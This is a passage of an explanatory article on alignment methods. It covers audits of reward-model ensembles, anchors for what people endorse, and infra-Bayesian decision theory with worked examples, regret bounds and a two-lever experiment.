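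### What audits of real reward models found

*Evaluator Ensembles* applied parts of this procedure to small reward models and language models. Four reward models from three families were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. With 32 candidates per prompt, using four reward models instead of one reduced the overstatement of the chosen answer's quality from 1.19 to 0.80 for one language model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for another. The loss of quality fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. These figures use another reward model as the only anchor, so they include its errors.

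A further test compared two alternative anchors, which were reward models from different families and not in the ensemble. Their rankings of answers correlated at 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. The choice of anchor also changed the estimated loss of quality on open-ended prompts, which was 4.0 with one and 7.3 with the other. Coming from different families did not make either model a reliable measure of quality.

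Mathematics problems have known answers, which allowed a firmer comparison of the rules for combining scores. About 37% of the 120 test problems had at least one correct solution among their 32 candidates. Choosing by the mean of five reward models found a correct solution on 10.0% of the problems, choosing by the minimum on 10.8%, and using the best single reward model on 7.5%. Neither the other rules nor CARE differed reliably from the mean. Averaged over all possible panels, five reward models did better than one by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), but every rule still failed to choose a correct solution on most of the problems that had one.

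The attempt to turn a two-anchor estimate into a guarantee failed for lack of data. With 80 pairs of answers, the typical estimate of v was 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61. All 855 combinations of panel, rule and search size therefore gave bounds no better than the limits of the scoring scale. *Evaluator Ensembles* calculates that a useful guarantee would need about 100,000 pairs. A smaller audit can still detect a large shared error, but it can't show that a small one is harmless.

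### Anchors for what people endorse

The planner has no list of correct answers to check against. The closest substitute is what townspeople accept after thinking about a plan, and she has to ask them to find out.

She can begin with pairs of plans that every member ranks the same way. If the true value is a member of the set or a mixture of members, it must rank them that way too. All her functions put (6, 6, 0) above (3, 3, 3). If townspeople who understand both plans prefer (3, 3, 3), the true value lies outside the set, and no weighting of the members can reproduce it. This test uses only rankings, so it needs no common scale. The maximin plan and the starting plan make a good first pair, since optimisation tends to reduce whatever the members leave out. Even if people agree with the members' shared ranking of one pair, they may reject the ranking of another.

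Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, developed a related test for robots. Someone might push a robot arm to keep a cup upright when none of the robot's candidate objectives includes the cup's angle. An ordinary learner would pick whichever candidate fits the push best. Their method also estimates how well any candidate explains the push, and changes the robot's objective very little if none explains it well. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a missing objective can look like slight noise in the person's behaviour, especially if the set is large enough to explain almost any single push. The planner has the same difficulty if 60 of 100 townspeople prefer (3, 3, 3), because she could attribute their answers to carelessness.

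Some answers are careless or unstable. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe a person who rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another person rated the harmfulness of a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100, and that of a reworded version at 0. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating questions later, rewording them and changing the order of the options.

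These checks detect unstable answers but miss stable misunderstandings. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass all of them. Asking that person twice gives two anchors with the same error. The audit will also miss the error if the reward models learned from people who read the word the same way.

The planner should therefore look for anchors that are likely to err in different ways. Quick surveys are cheap, but *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) criticises methods that collect instinctive preferences without letting people weigh reasons. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) cites consumer research in which prompting people to reflect on trade-offs made their stated preferences more stable. The paper uses a language model to guide this reflection. If that model shares the ensemble's biases,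 it could pass them on to the anchor, so a human facilitator would be safer for an audit.

Another possible anchor is people's verdict after they have lived with the result. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines reflective endorsement as how far someone still supports a course of events, judged by the preferences they have at the end. Such a verdict can reveal concerns nobody thought of beforehand. But the events may have changed what the person wants, and the verdict comes too late if the town has already built on its meadow. The planner could instead consult residents of a town that made a similar choice, or try a small change she can undo.

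She might then compare their verdict with that of a local panel that has discussed the plan. If the two groups disagree, averaging their ratings would hide the most useful information. Asking both groups for their reasons may reveal a concern that no member of her set includes.

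## Planning with hypotheses that describe only part of the world

The planner can look for a missing value by asking townspeople about her plan. Her beliefs about the world may also leave out the truth, and she often has nobody to ask about that. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed *infra-Bayesianism*, a decision theory for this situation, and first set it out in a series of posts in 2020. It uses worst-case reasoning over sets of probability distributions. The utility function stays fixed and known, so the theory deals with wrong beliefs but not wrong values.

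### How a Bayesian learner fails when the truth is missing

A Bayesian learner starts with a *prior*, which gives each hypothesis about the world a probability, and revises those probabilities as evidence arrives. If the true hypothesis has a positive prior probability, the learner's predictions about what will happen under its own policy eventually match the truth. If the true hypothesis has zero prior probability, the predictions are not guaranteed to do so.

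Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, illustrates this with a coin. The learner assumes that the flips are independent and that every bias is equally likely at the start. After h heads in n flips, it therefore gives heads a probability of

(h + 1) / (n + 2)

on the next flip. Suppose the coin in fact alternates between heads and tails. None of the learner's hypotheses is true, but its estimate settles near one half, which is the best approximation available to it.

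Now suppose the coin gives 1 head, then 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. After the run of 16 heads, the learner has seen 21 heads and 10 tails, so it gives heads a probability of 22/33, or two thirds. The next 32 flips are all tails. The learner gives heads the higher probability for the first 11 of them. By the end of the run it gives tails a probability of 0.66, but the next 64 flips are all heads. Each stretch of wrong predictions is about twice as long as the one before, and the estimate never settles.

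A designer who thinks of doubling runs can add them to the prior. But Gelb argues that the real world will always be missing from the prior, because the world contains the agent, and an agent can't hold a hypothesis that takes more computation than it can perform. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy says Bayesian agents have a "dogmatic belief" that the world has low computational complexity.

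A commenter on Gelb's post objected that a learner doesn't always need to compute its hypotheses. Suppose one of two rules labels every network of points, and the learner has to find out which. One rule gives the size of the largest group in which every pair of points is connected, and the other gives the size of the largest group in which no pair is. Both are hard to compute for large networks, but the label of a single fully connected network is enough to tell which rule applies. Another commenter accepted the example but called such cases contrived. It seems very unlikely that anyone could write down a learnable class of hypotheses that includes an exact description of the universe.

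### A bettor against a predictor

Gelb's other example shows how the problem can cost money. There are two yes-or-no questions, and the answer to each is independently yes with probability one half. A powerful predictor called Omega chooses which one to ask. The bettor can bet on yes, bet on no or decline to bet. A correct bet wins $1.10 and an incorrect one loses $1.

Bob, a Bayesian, has a single probability distribution over the two answers and Omega's choice of question. He also assumes that his bet has no effect on the right answer. Whatever his distribution is, at least one answer to the question asked must have a probability of one half or more. He therefore always finds a bet that he expects to gain at least

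0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.05

But Omega knows the answers and can predict Bob's bets, so it asks a question that Bob will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob is safe only if he would get both right, which has a probability of one quarter. His true expected result per round is

0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1 = −$0.475

Bob could stop losing by believing that his bets influence the answers, but that would be a strange belief about cause and effect.

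Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, uses a credal set containing every distribution in which the four combinations of answers are equally likely, with no restriction on how Omega's choice depends on them. She scores each plan by its lowest expected result over the set. If she bets on both questions, then in the worst distribution Omega asks one she got wrong whenever there is one, and the score is −0.475. If she bets on only one question, Omega can ask it exactly when she is wrong, and the score is −0.5. Refusing to bet scores zero, so she refuses.

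Ingrid's refusal depends on Omega's ability to foresee everything she does. If she could answer by tossing a fair coin that Omega couldn't predict, she would be right half the time whichever question it asked, and gain 5 cents a round on average. Randomising closes the gap between the two sides of the minimax equation here, as it did in Sion's example. Kosoy and Appel's original theory uses policies without randomness and treats any coin as part of the environment, so a hypothesis can allow for the coin being biased or predictable.

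### A hypothesis that leaves some facts open

On AXRP, Kosoy explains these sets using an infinite sequence of bits. One hypothesis might be that every second bit is 0. Its credal set contains all the distributions that give this pattern a probability of 1, whatever they predict about the other bits. Those bits could be random, follow a complicated rule or be impossible to compute.

No single distribution can leave the remaining bits open in this way. A Bayesian who treats each one as equally likely to be 0 or 1 makes a definite prediction that about half of them will be 1s in the long run. Averaging over the credal set doesn't leave them open either, because the average is also a single distribution.

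If the agent can act, a hypothesis H assigns a credal set H(π) to every policy π, where a policy is a complete plan for what to do after each possible history. The policy's value under the hypothesis is

value(π, H) = the minimum, over all P in H(π), of the expected utility under P

If the true distribution is in H(π), the policy's true expected utility can't be lower than this number. A floor gives the same guarantee when the true value is in the admissible set. Realizability is still necessary, but in a weaker form, because a hypothesis only has to be correct about the facts it constrains. It can therefore be short and easy to compute even if a full description of the world would be long and hard to compute.

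A hypothesis that allows everything is certain to be correct, but it guarantees only the worst possible outcome. A more specific hypothesis guarantees a better outcome but is more likely to be false. An infra-Bayesian agent therefore considers many hypotheses of varying specificity at once.

### Weighted mixtures and unweighted unions

There are two ways to combine hypotheses. In a *weighted mixture*, each hypothesis has a prior weight, and the agent takes the worst case separately within each one before averaging:

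value(π) = w₁ × value(π, H₁) + … + wₖ × value(π, Hₖ)

In an *unweighted union*, the agent puts the distributions into one set and takes the worst case over that set. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) uses mixtures for uncertainty that an agent can reasonably average over, and unions for *Knightian uncertainty*, where there are no grounds for choosing probabilities. A belief can nest one inside the other.

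The planner in the earlier example is choosing between the hillside clinic, worth 1.55, and the riverside clinic, worth 2, or 0 if the river floods. Her first hypothesis is that the chance of a flood is between 10% and 20%, the estimates from her two river models. Her second is that a dam operator upstream controls the river, so the chance could be anything from 0 to 100%. The riverside clinic's worst-case value is 1.6 under the first hypothesis and 0 under the second.

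| How the planner combines the hypotheses | Riverside | Hillside |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture with weights 0.98 and 0.02 | 1.568 | 1.55 |
| Mixture with weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.44 | 1.55 |
| Union | 0 | 1.55 |

Under the union, the second hypothesis, about the dam operator, determines the planner's choice however implausible it is, just as 0.1√y determined how she spent her budget. Under the mixture, it affects her choice only in proportion to its weight, and she builds by the river if she gives the first hypothesis a weight above about 0.97.

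A mixture is itself a credal set. It contains every distribution that can be formed by choosing one distribution from each hypothesis and averaging them using the weights. With weights of 0.98 and 0.02, the flood chances range from 9.8% to 21.6%, and the upper end gives the riverside clinic its score of 1.568.

Mixtures also deal well with hypotheses under which nothing the agent does matters. Suppose the planner gives a weight of one half to the possibility that the dam will burst and make both clinics worthless, and halves the other two weights from 0.98 and 0.02 to 0.49 and 0.01. Both scores fall, but the riverside clinic still leads by 0.784 to 0.775. Under a union, both clinics would score zero and the planner would have no basis for choosing between them.

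So infra-Bayesianism is less pessimistic than plain maximin, which makes it more practical. But somebody has to choose the prior weights, and the decision can depend on them, as the first two rows of the table show.

### Why conditioning each distribution separately breaks plans

An agent with a single distribution learns from evidence by *conditioning*, which means discarding the outcomes that the evidence has ruled out and rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to one. An agent with a credal set can condition every distribution in the set, but this can go wrong when the agent also plans for the worst case. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2011) analyses why.

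One symptom is *dilation*, where evidence makes beliefs less precise. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin twice, and the second toss may depend on the first in any way. Before the first toss, the probability that the second lands heads is exactly one half. Seeing the first toss widens this to anything from 0 to 1, because the two tosses might always match or always differ.

Dilation can be reasonable in itself, but it can make an agent abandon a good plan. In one of Grünwald and Halpern's examples, someone has to predict whether a quantity Y is 0 or 1, and loses one point for a wrong prediction. They know that Y is 1 with probability two thirds. They will first see another quantity X, also 0 or 1, but they know nothing about how X and Y are related. The best plan before seeing X is to predict 1 whatever X turns out to be, which has an expected loss of one third of a point.

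Once they see X and condition each distribution on it, every probability for Y is possible. The best choice under the worst-case rule is then to toss a fair coin, for an expected loss of one half. This happens whether X is 0 or 1, so they know beforehand that they will drop the plan. They would accept an extra loss of up to a sixth of a point to avoid seeing X.

Grünwald and Halpern explain the conflict by imagining a game against a bookie who picks the worst distribution from the set. The advance plan is right if the bookie has to choose before anyone sees X, and conditioning is right if the bookie can choose afterwards. An agent that makes a plan and later conditions has switched from the first game to the second.

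The two games lead to the same decisions if every observation has a positive probability under every distribution and the set is *rectangular*, a condition due to the economists Epstein and Schneider. Roughly, a set is rectangular if you can take the probabilities of the observations from one member, and the probabilities after each observation from other members, without leaving the set. The set in the prediction example is not rectangular. Under some members, Y is certain to be 0 when X is 0, and under others, Y is certain to be 0 when X is 1. Combining these would make Y always 0, which contradicts the known probability of two thirds.

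A designer could use only rectangular sets, but that would exclude simple partial knowledge like the two-thirds figure. The alternative is to change the update rule so that the agent keeps to the original game. Gilboa and Schmeidler published an equivalent rule in 1993, stated in terms of preferences between actions. According to Kosoy on AXRP, the main novelty of infra-Bayesianism is that it connects such imprecise probabilities to reinforcement learning.

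### Scaled measures with an offset

Conditioning loses two pieces of information. In *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped*, adamShimi (2021) describes the first as the relative probabilities of the environments. If one distribution gave the observation a probability of 50% and another gave it 1%, the two count equally after conditioning. The second is the utility the agent would have received if it had observed something else. A plan may be good because it balances outcomes across different branches of the future, and conditioning removes the branches that didn't occur.

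An *affine measure* records both. It is a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution, λ is a scale that is never negative, and b is an offset that is never negative either. Its score for a utility function f is

λ × (expected value of f under μ) + b

An ordinary distribution is an affine measure with λ = 1 and b = 0. A plan's score under a set of affine measures is its lowest score under any measure in the set.

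Now suppose the agent observes an event L. Let g be the utility that the agent's plan would have produced in each outcome outside L, and write m for λμ. The update replaces each pair (m, b) with

(m restricted to L, b + the sum of m × g over the outcomes outside L)

The scale shrinks according to how likely the observation was, and the value of the ruled-out branches moves into the offset.

Suppose the planner will decide what to build after the winter, and measures utility from 0 to 1. She has two models and no basis for weighting them:

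- Under model A, the winter is wet with a probability of 0.5. After a wet winter, a riverside clinic has an expected utility of 0.8.
- Under model B, the winter is wet with a probability of 0.1, but floods usually follow, so the riverside clinic has an expected utility of 0.2.

A hillside clinic is worth 0.5 after a wet winter under both models. If the winter is dry, the town will build a reservoir instead, worth 0.4 under model A and 0.6 under model B.

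The winter turns out wet. For model A, the scale becomes 0.5 and the offset becomes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, the value of the reservoir in the dry branch. For model B, the scale becomes 0.1 and the offset becomes 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The next table compares this update with plain conditioning and with an update that changes only the scale.

| Update and site | Model A | Model B | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
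| Conditioning, riverside | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Conditioning, hillside | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Scale only, riverside | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Scale only, hillside | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Scale and offset, riverside | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Scale and offset, hillside | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.45 |

Before the winter, the planner's best plan was to build by the river if the winter was wet, with a worst-case expected utility of 0.56 against 0.45. Only the full update preserves that plan. Changing the scale alone fails because it shrinks model B's scores towards zero, which gives the least successful model the most influence over the minimum. The offset corrects this by accounting for the fact that, under model B, most of the expected value comes from dry winters.

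The agreement holds in general. Before the observation, a plan's score under one affine measure is the sum of its value inside L, its value outside L and the old offset. After the update, the restricted measure gives the value inside L, and the new offset contains the other two terms. The sums are equal for every member of the set, so the update can't change the minimum or the ranking of plans for what to do next. Decision theorists call this property *dynamic consistency*.

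The rule also fixes the problem in Grünwald and Halpern's example. Suppose a correct prediction of Y scores 1, and the agent has planned to predict 1 whatever X is. It then sees that X is 0. Predicting 1 now has a worst-case score of two thirds, including the value stored from the other branch. Predicting by a fair coin toss has a worst-case score of one third, which occurs when Y is 1 exactly when X is 0, because the stored value is then zero.

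### Rescaling and infradistributions

After an update, the scores no longer run from 0 to 1, so the last step is to rescale them. In the planner's case, the lowest score would be 0.2 (from model A's offset) if everything after a wet winter had a utility of 0, and 0.64 (from model B) if everything had a utility of 1. Subtracting 0.2 from every score and dividing by the difference, 0.44, gives the riverside clinic 0.82 and the hillside clinic 0.57. The ranking stays the same, but the new scores are not probabilities of success.

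With a single distribution, the difference between those two lowest scores is the probability of the observation, and the procedure reduces to Bayes' rule. In a weighted mixture, the update multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the difference for that hypothesis, then rescales the weights to sum to one. A hypothesis drops out if the difference is zero, which happens when nothing the agent does after the observation could affect the worst case.

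An *infradistribution* is a non-empty, closed, convex set of affine measures with this scaling, and it must also meet a few technical conditions. A credal set is the simplest kind. The full theory also allows measures with negative parts, but adamShimi explains that these mainly make the mathematics work and that the measures determining the scores have no negative parts.

An infradistribution can also be thought of as a rule that assigns a number to each utility function. Under an ordinary distribution, the number for the average of two bets is the average of their numbers, but under an infradistribution it can be higher. Suppose an urn contains red and black balls in unknown proportions. A bet that pays 1 on red has a worst-case value of 0, and so does the same bet on black. Half of each bet pays 0.5 whichever colour is drawn, so worst-case planning favours hedging.

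Aryal and colleagues store only the extreme points of such a set, for the same reason that the planner needs to check only the extreme points of her own set. The update is linear before rescaling, so it never creates new extreme points, and the program can update each stored pair separately.

Unlike Bayes' rule, this rule requires an agent to know its utility function and what it would have done in the branches that didn't happen before it can update. adamShimi notes that the theory doesn't solve the problem of calculating the value of those branches, which could be a large task for an agent with many possible histories.

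### What it means to learn a partial hypothesis

An agent that starts with many hypotheses should eventually do about as well as if it had known the right one. To make this precise, Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, describe a game of T rounds. An adversary first picks a true hypothesis h\* from a known class and keeps it secret. In each round:

1. The learner chooses an action x.
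2. The adversary chooses any distribution from the credal set h\*(x).
3. The learner sees an outcome drawn from that distribution and receives a reward that depends on the action and the outcome.

Let V\* be the best worst-case expected reward per round that any single action guarantees under h\*. The learner's *regret* is

T × V\* − the learner's expected total reward

The comparison is therefore with someone who knows the true hypothesis but not what the adversary will do within it. Kosoy (2024) introduced this setting in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* and proved regret bounds for some classes of hypotheses.

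Suppose that under the true hypothesis, action A has an average reward between 0.6 and 0.9, and action B between 0.3 and 1. Then V\* is 0.6, because A guarantees the higher reward. A learner that collects 580 points over 1,000 rounds has a regret of 20. If A yields 0.9 throughout, always choosing A gives a regret of −300. If A yields 0.6 and B would have yielded 1, always choosing A gives a regret of zero, although B would have produced 400 more points. Regret of this kind measures whether the learner gets the reward that the hypothesis guarantees, and excludes any further reward that the hypothesis allows but does not guarantee.

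A class of hypotheses is *learnable* if a single learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, whichever hypothesis in the class is true. If the regret after T rounds is 10√T, for example, it averages 1 point per round over the first 100 rounds and 0.1 over the first 10,000.

The learner doesn't have to identify the true hypothesis. If the adversary always acts as though a narrower hypothesis were true, no evidence can distinguish that hypothesis from the true one. But Kosoy and Pathak point out that the learner doesn't need to know about possibilities that the adversary never uses. Their simplest algorithm starts with a guess about which average outcomes each action can produce. It tries any action for which the guess allows no outcome, and otherwise picks the action with the best worst case under the guess. It repeats that action many times, and enlarges the guess if the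 average result falls outside it. Because the guess starts too narrow, it makes actions look better than they are, and the learner keeps trying an overrated action until it has corrected the guess from the results.

Some classes of hypotheses aren't learnable, even when each hypothesis leaves some facts open. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. One leads to a reward of 1 in every later round and the other to 0 forever, and nothing shows which is which. If the class contains both possibilities, any choice risks a regret that grows by up to 1 every round.

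Where a class is learnable, the agent doesn't need a separate learning rule. Suppose the class is countable, the prior gives every hypothesis a positive weight, and the agent follows the policy with the highest prior-weighted value. Define a policy's shortfall under a hypothesis as the best worst-case value per round that any policy has there, minus the policy's own. Shortfalls are never negative, so for each hypothesis i,

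shortfall under i ≤ (prior-weighted average shortfall) / wᵢ

The agent's policy has the smallest possible average shortfall across the hypotheses. If some other method can learn the class, its average shortfall approaches zero as the future that matters gets longer. The agent's average shortfall must then approach zero too, and so must its shortfall under each hypothesis. The bound is weak for unlikely hypotheses. If the average shortfall is 0.002 per round, the agent's shortfall under a hypothesis with a weight of 0.01 could still be 0.2 per round.

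### Environments that predict the agent

*Newcomb's problem* is the best-known example of an environment that responds to what the agent is going to do. In the version that Aryal and colleagues use, a transparent box holds $1, and an opaque box holds $10 if a predictor, Omega, expected the agent to take only the opaque box, and nothing otherwise. The agent can take the opaque box or both. Whatever the opaque box holds, taking both boxes gives $1 more than taking only that one, but an agent that Omega expects to take both finds the opaque box empty.

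On AXRP, Kosoy explains how an infra-Bayesian agent can represent a perfect predictor without modelling how it works. The hypothesis allows the predictor to make any prediction, but assigns infinite utility to outcomes where the prediction is false. Such outcomes never happen, so the hypothesis fits everything the agent observes. They also can't be the worst case, because their utility is infinite. With a correct prediction, the agent gets $10 for taking one box and $1 for taking both, so it takes one. In a later version of the theory, a false prediction leads to an empty set of distributions, which represents an impossibility. This has the same effect because the minimum over an empty set is infinite.

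If the predictor is right with a known probability α, taking one box has an expected value of 10α, and taking both has an expected value of 11 − 10α. Taking one box is better when α is above 0.55.

The offset also helps in a related problem called *counterfactual mugging*. Omega tosses a fair coin and asks the agent for $100 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, Omega pays $1 million, but only to an agent that would have paid the $100 after heads. An agent that conditions on heads counts only the $100 loss and refuses. The infra-Bayesian offset retains the contribution from the tails branch, which is half of $1 million for a policy of paying. That policy's expected payoff is therefore $500,000 − $50 = $499,950, while the expected payoff of refusing is zero.

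Kosoy illustrates a limit of this treatment with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills the second box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone when it sees that the box is full. If the predictor wrongly expects the agent to take both, it leaves the box empty. The agent then never sees a full box and can't prove the prediction false, so the promise of infinite utility has no effect. Kosoy and Appel's method requires a condition they call *pseudocausality*, under which outcomes can't depend on what the agent would do in a situation that has no chance of occurring. adamShimi notes that an imperfect predictor satisfies this condition, because the box then has some chance of being full whatever the agent's policy.

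## What infra-Bayesian guarantees cover and what they cost

An infra-Bayesian agent can plan with a hypothesis that describes only part of the world. Its performance depends on how quickly it learns which hypotheses to rely on and how much reward those hypotheses guarantee. Recent theorems bound how much reward an agent loses while it learns. The guaranteed reward depends on what the designer assumes.

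### Learning around an unpredictable part

Kosoy gives the example of a city that decides each day how to set its traffic lights. One road runs from a residential area to the beach, another runs from the same area to the cinema, and a third crosses both. Under the hypothesis, average traffic on the third road and the average number of leisure trips are both constant. The hypothesis does not specify how residents divide those trips between beach and cinema, which may depend on the weather, the films or the lights themselves.

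Suppose every light is red for 30 seconds and green for 30 seconds. A driver meets a red light half the time and then waits 15 seconds on average, so the average wait per crossing is 7.5 seconds. A leisure trip has one crossing and a trip on the third road has two. The total wait is therefore the same however the residents divide their trips. If the beach road had longer red lights than the cinema road, in the worst case everyone would go to the beach.

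Common learning methods don't suit this problem. Some assume that each setting of the lights has a fixed distribution of results. Others let the results change from day to day but assume that the reward varies smoothly with the setting. It might not, because drivers could change their habits abruptly when a red light lasts longer than a certain time.

Kosoy's algorithm keeps every hypothesis that fits the data so far and acts on the one that guarantees the most. It repeats the chosen action until the average outcome rules out a substantial part of the remaining hypotheses. After N rounds, its regret is at most of the order of

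R × Z² × W^(5/6) × √N / S

ignoring logarithmic factors and a term that grows more slowly. Z is the number of dimensions needed to describe the hypotheses, and W is the number of conditions each hypothesis places on the average outcome. R is large when some changes to a hypothesis affect its predictions far more than others. S is small when those conditions meet the edge of the possible outcomes at a shallow angle. Because of the √N, the average regret per round halves each time the number of rounds quadruples. Regret grows only like log N if the best action's guaranteed reward always exceeds, by a fixed margin, the most that any worse action could yield.

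The most restrictive assumption is that each condition must be an equation, such as "leisure trips average 0.8". Designers often know only an inequality, such as "the chance of a flood is at most 20%". Kosoy proves that a simple family of inequalities in D dimensions can force regret of order N^((D−3)/(D−1)). With D = 21 this is N^0.9, so halving the average regret takes about 1,000 times as many rounds instead of four times.

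### Hypotheses as bettors

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) studies partial hypotheses more generally. The agent predicts outcomes with a kind of betting market in which each hypothesis has a bettor. It sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If a hypothesis is true and the odds stray outside its credal set, its bettor makes money on average. No bettor can end up with more than the total wealth, so over time the odds must come close to what the true hypothesis allows.

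For a list of n hypotheses, the total prediction error over all rounds is at most log(2n/δ), with probability at least 1 − δ. The error in one round is the squared Hellinger distance, which measures from 0 to 1 how far the odds are from the nearest distribution that the true hypothesis allows. For δ = 0.01, the limit is 12.2 with 1,000 hypotheses and 19.1 with a million, so a designer can add many loose hypotheses to the specific ones without needing much more data.

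Predictions can be too high even when they agree with a true hypothesis. Suppose the hypothesis is that an action yields at least 0.7 on average. If the action really yields 0.8 and the agent predicts 0.9, both figures fit the hypothesis, so the bettor for that hypothesis has nothing to gain. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor, who profits whenever rewards are lower than the odds imply. With δ = 0.01, this limits the total overestimate to about 470 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.047 per round.

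The agent then randomises its actions to keep regret low under every hypothesis that its predictions nearly satisfy. Whether the class is learnable depends largely on how fast the lowest regret it can guarantee shrinks as "nearly" becomes stricter. Appel and Kosoy prove that if it shrinks too slowly, no algorithm can learn the class at a useful rate. Their algorithm succeeds if it shrinks fast enough and the prediction errors stay small. In Kosoy's earlier setting, the new method reduces the factor Z² to Z.

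The guarantees also cover tasks made up of repeated episodes of several steps each. With H steps, s situations and a actions, the bound on regret after T episodes is on the order of H√(s³aT). For ten steps, five situations and two actions, this is about 158√T. Even ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound falls below the most the agent could lose only after 25,000 episodes. Appel and Kosoy also acknowledge that their algorithm is not computationally efficient.

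### What must still be true

These guarantees hold only if the environment satisfies at least one hypothesis in the class in every round. If it satisfies several, an agent with low regret under every hypothesis will, in the long run, earn at least about as much reward as the most favourable of them guarantees. Adding a loose hypothesis therefore doesn't reduce what the agent can expect when a more specific one is also true.

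If no hypothesis is true, the regret bounds don't apply. Suppose the city's hypothesis puts leisure trips at 0.8 and traffic on the third road at 0.5, on a scale where 1 is the most a road can carry. With 30-second lights, the total wait is 7.5 × 0.8 + 15 × 0.5 = 13.5. If a festival raises leisure trips to 1, the hypothesis is false and the wait rises to 15. The designer can allow for this by assuming only that leisure trips are at most 1, but can then guarantee only a wait of at most 15. With a hypothesis that allows any traffic at all, the designer can guarantee only a wait of at most 30.

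Even a hypothesis that allows any observations can be useful. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes an agent with two actions, one of which always has a higher loss than the other. The agent expects each observation to depend only on its latest action and on chance. It takes the higher-loss action for as long as the observations strictly alternate between 0 and 1, and switches to the other for good when they stop. Under all its hypotheses a long alternation is very unlikely, so its expected regret is tiny. If the observations keep alternating, however, it never stops taking the higher-loss action. A designer can rule out this behaviour by adding a hypothesis that allows any observations, because the lower-loss action has the better worst case whatever the agent sees. The paper still calls the general guarantees that anyone can currently prove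 "pretty weak", though it suggests the theory may bring better ones closer.

The theorems also rely on the agent being able to recover from its mistakes. In both settings, an action has the same credal set in every round or episode, so no mistake permanently reduces what the agent can achieve. A real agent can make irreversible mistakes, such as destroying itself or something it can't replace.

### An experiment with a trapped lever

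Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learner, for problems with few possible outcomes and no lasting state. In their main test, an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world, that is all it has to learn. In a risky world, the lever that gives the reward more often also occasionally causes a loss of 1,000.

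The Bayesian agents start with a probability that the world is risky. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns no probabilities to the two kinds of world and assumes the worse case, but it uses ordinary probabilities to represent which lever gives the higher reward. The table shows the results for agents that always choose the action they rate highest.

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
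|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The regrets are consistent with runs of 100 rounds in which each pull of the trapped lever has a 1% chance of catastrophe. Each pull then loses 10 on average to the trap and gains 0.4 in ordinary reward, a net loss of 9.6. If so, the infra-Bayesian agent typically pulled the trapped lever once. The misinformed Bayesian agent seems to have pulled it until the first catastrophe, since 100 pulls at 1% each would cause at least one catastrophe in 63% of runs.

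In the mostly safe worlds, a regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 pulls of the worse lever. The infra-Bayesian agent learned which lever gave the higher reward and then avoided it, because in a risky world that lever would be the trap. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because Aryal and colleagues compare each agent with someone who knows everything about the world, while the baseline in the theorems is what a hypothesis guarantees. If either kind of world is possible, the most an agent can guarantee is 0.3 a round, and the infra-Bayesian agent gets that.

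The comparison depends heavily on the Bayesian's prior. With these payoffs, avoiding the better-paying lever gives the higher average reward whenever the chance of a risky world is above 4%. A Bayesian who put that chance at 10% would also have avoided it, and the Bayesian with the correct prior matched the infra-Bayesian agent exactly. So the experiment shows that worst-case reasoning protects against a severely mistaken prior, not that it beats Bayesian reasoning in general.

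In another test, the first lever's chance of paying is between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second's is between 0.4 and 0.8, and either may change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always picks the second, whose chance of paying is never below 0.4. It loses at most 0.3 a round compared with the better lever, whereas an agent that always picks the first can lose 0.5. But the Bayesian agents in this test were certain of one extreme combination of chances. Aryal and colleagues note that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also pick the second lever. The infra-Bayesian agent would keep picking the second lever even if the first paid more for a long time.

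### Is the agent too pessimistic?

Critics object that the unknown parts of the world are rarely as hostile as a worst-case rule assumes. A participant in the forum thread *is infra bayesianism applicable to value learning* points out that random disturbances can help when things are bad enough. For example, someone who scores below 20% on a quiz with five options per question would do better by guessing at random.

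Kosoy's reply to the general charge is that an infra-Bayesian agent has a prior over many hypotheses and takes the worst case only within each one. For example, one hypothesis may limit the chance of having a stroke in the next few seconds, and an agent that learns this hypothesis can plan accordingly. On this view, the agent assumes the worst only about what is "not only unknown but unknowable".

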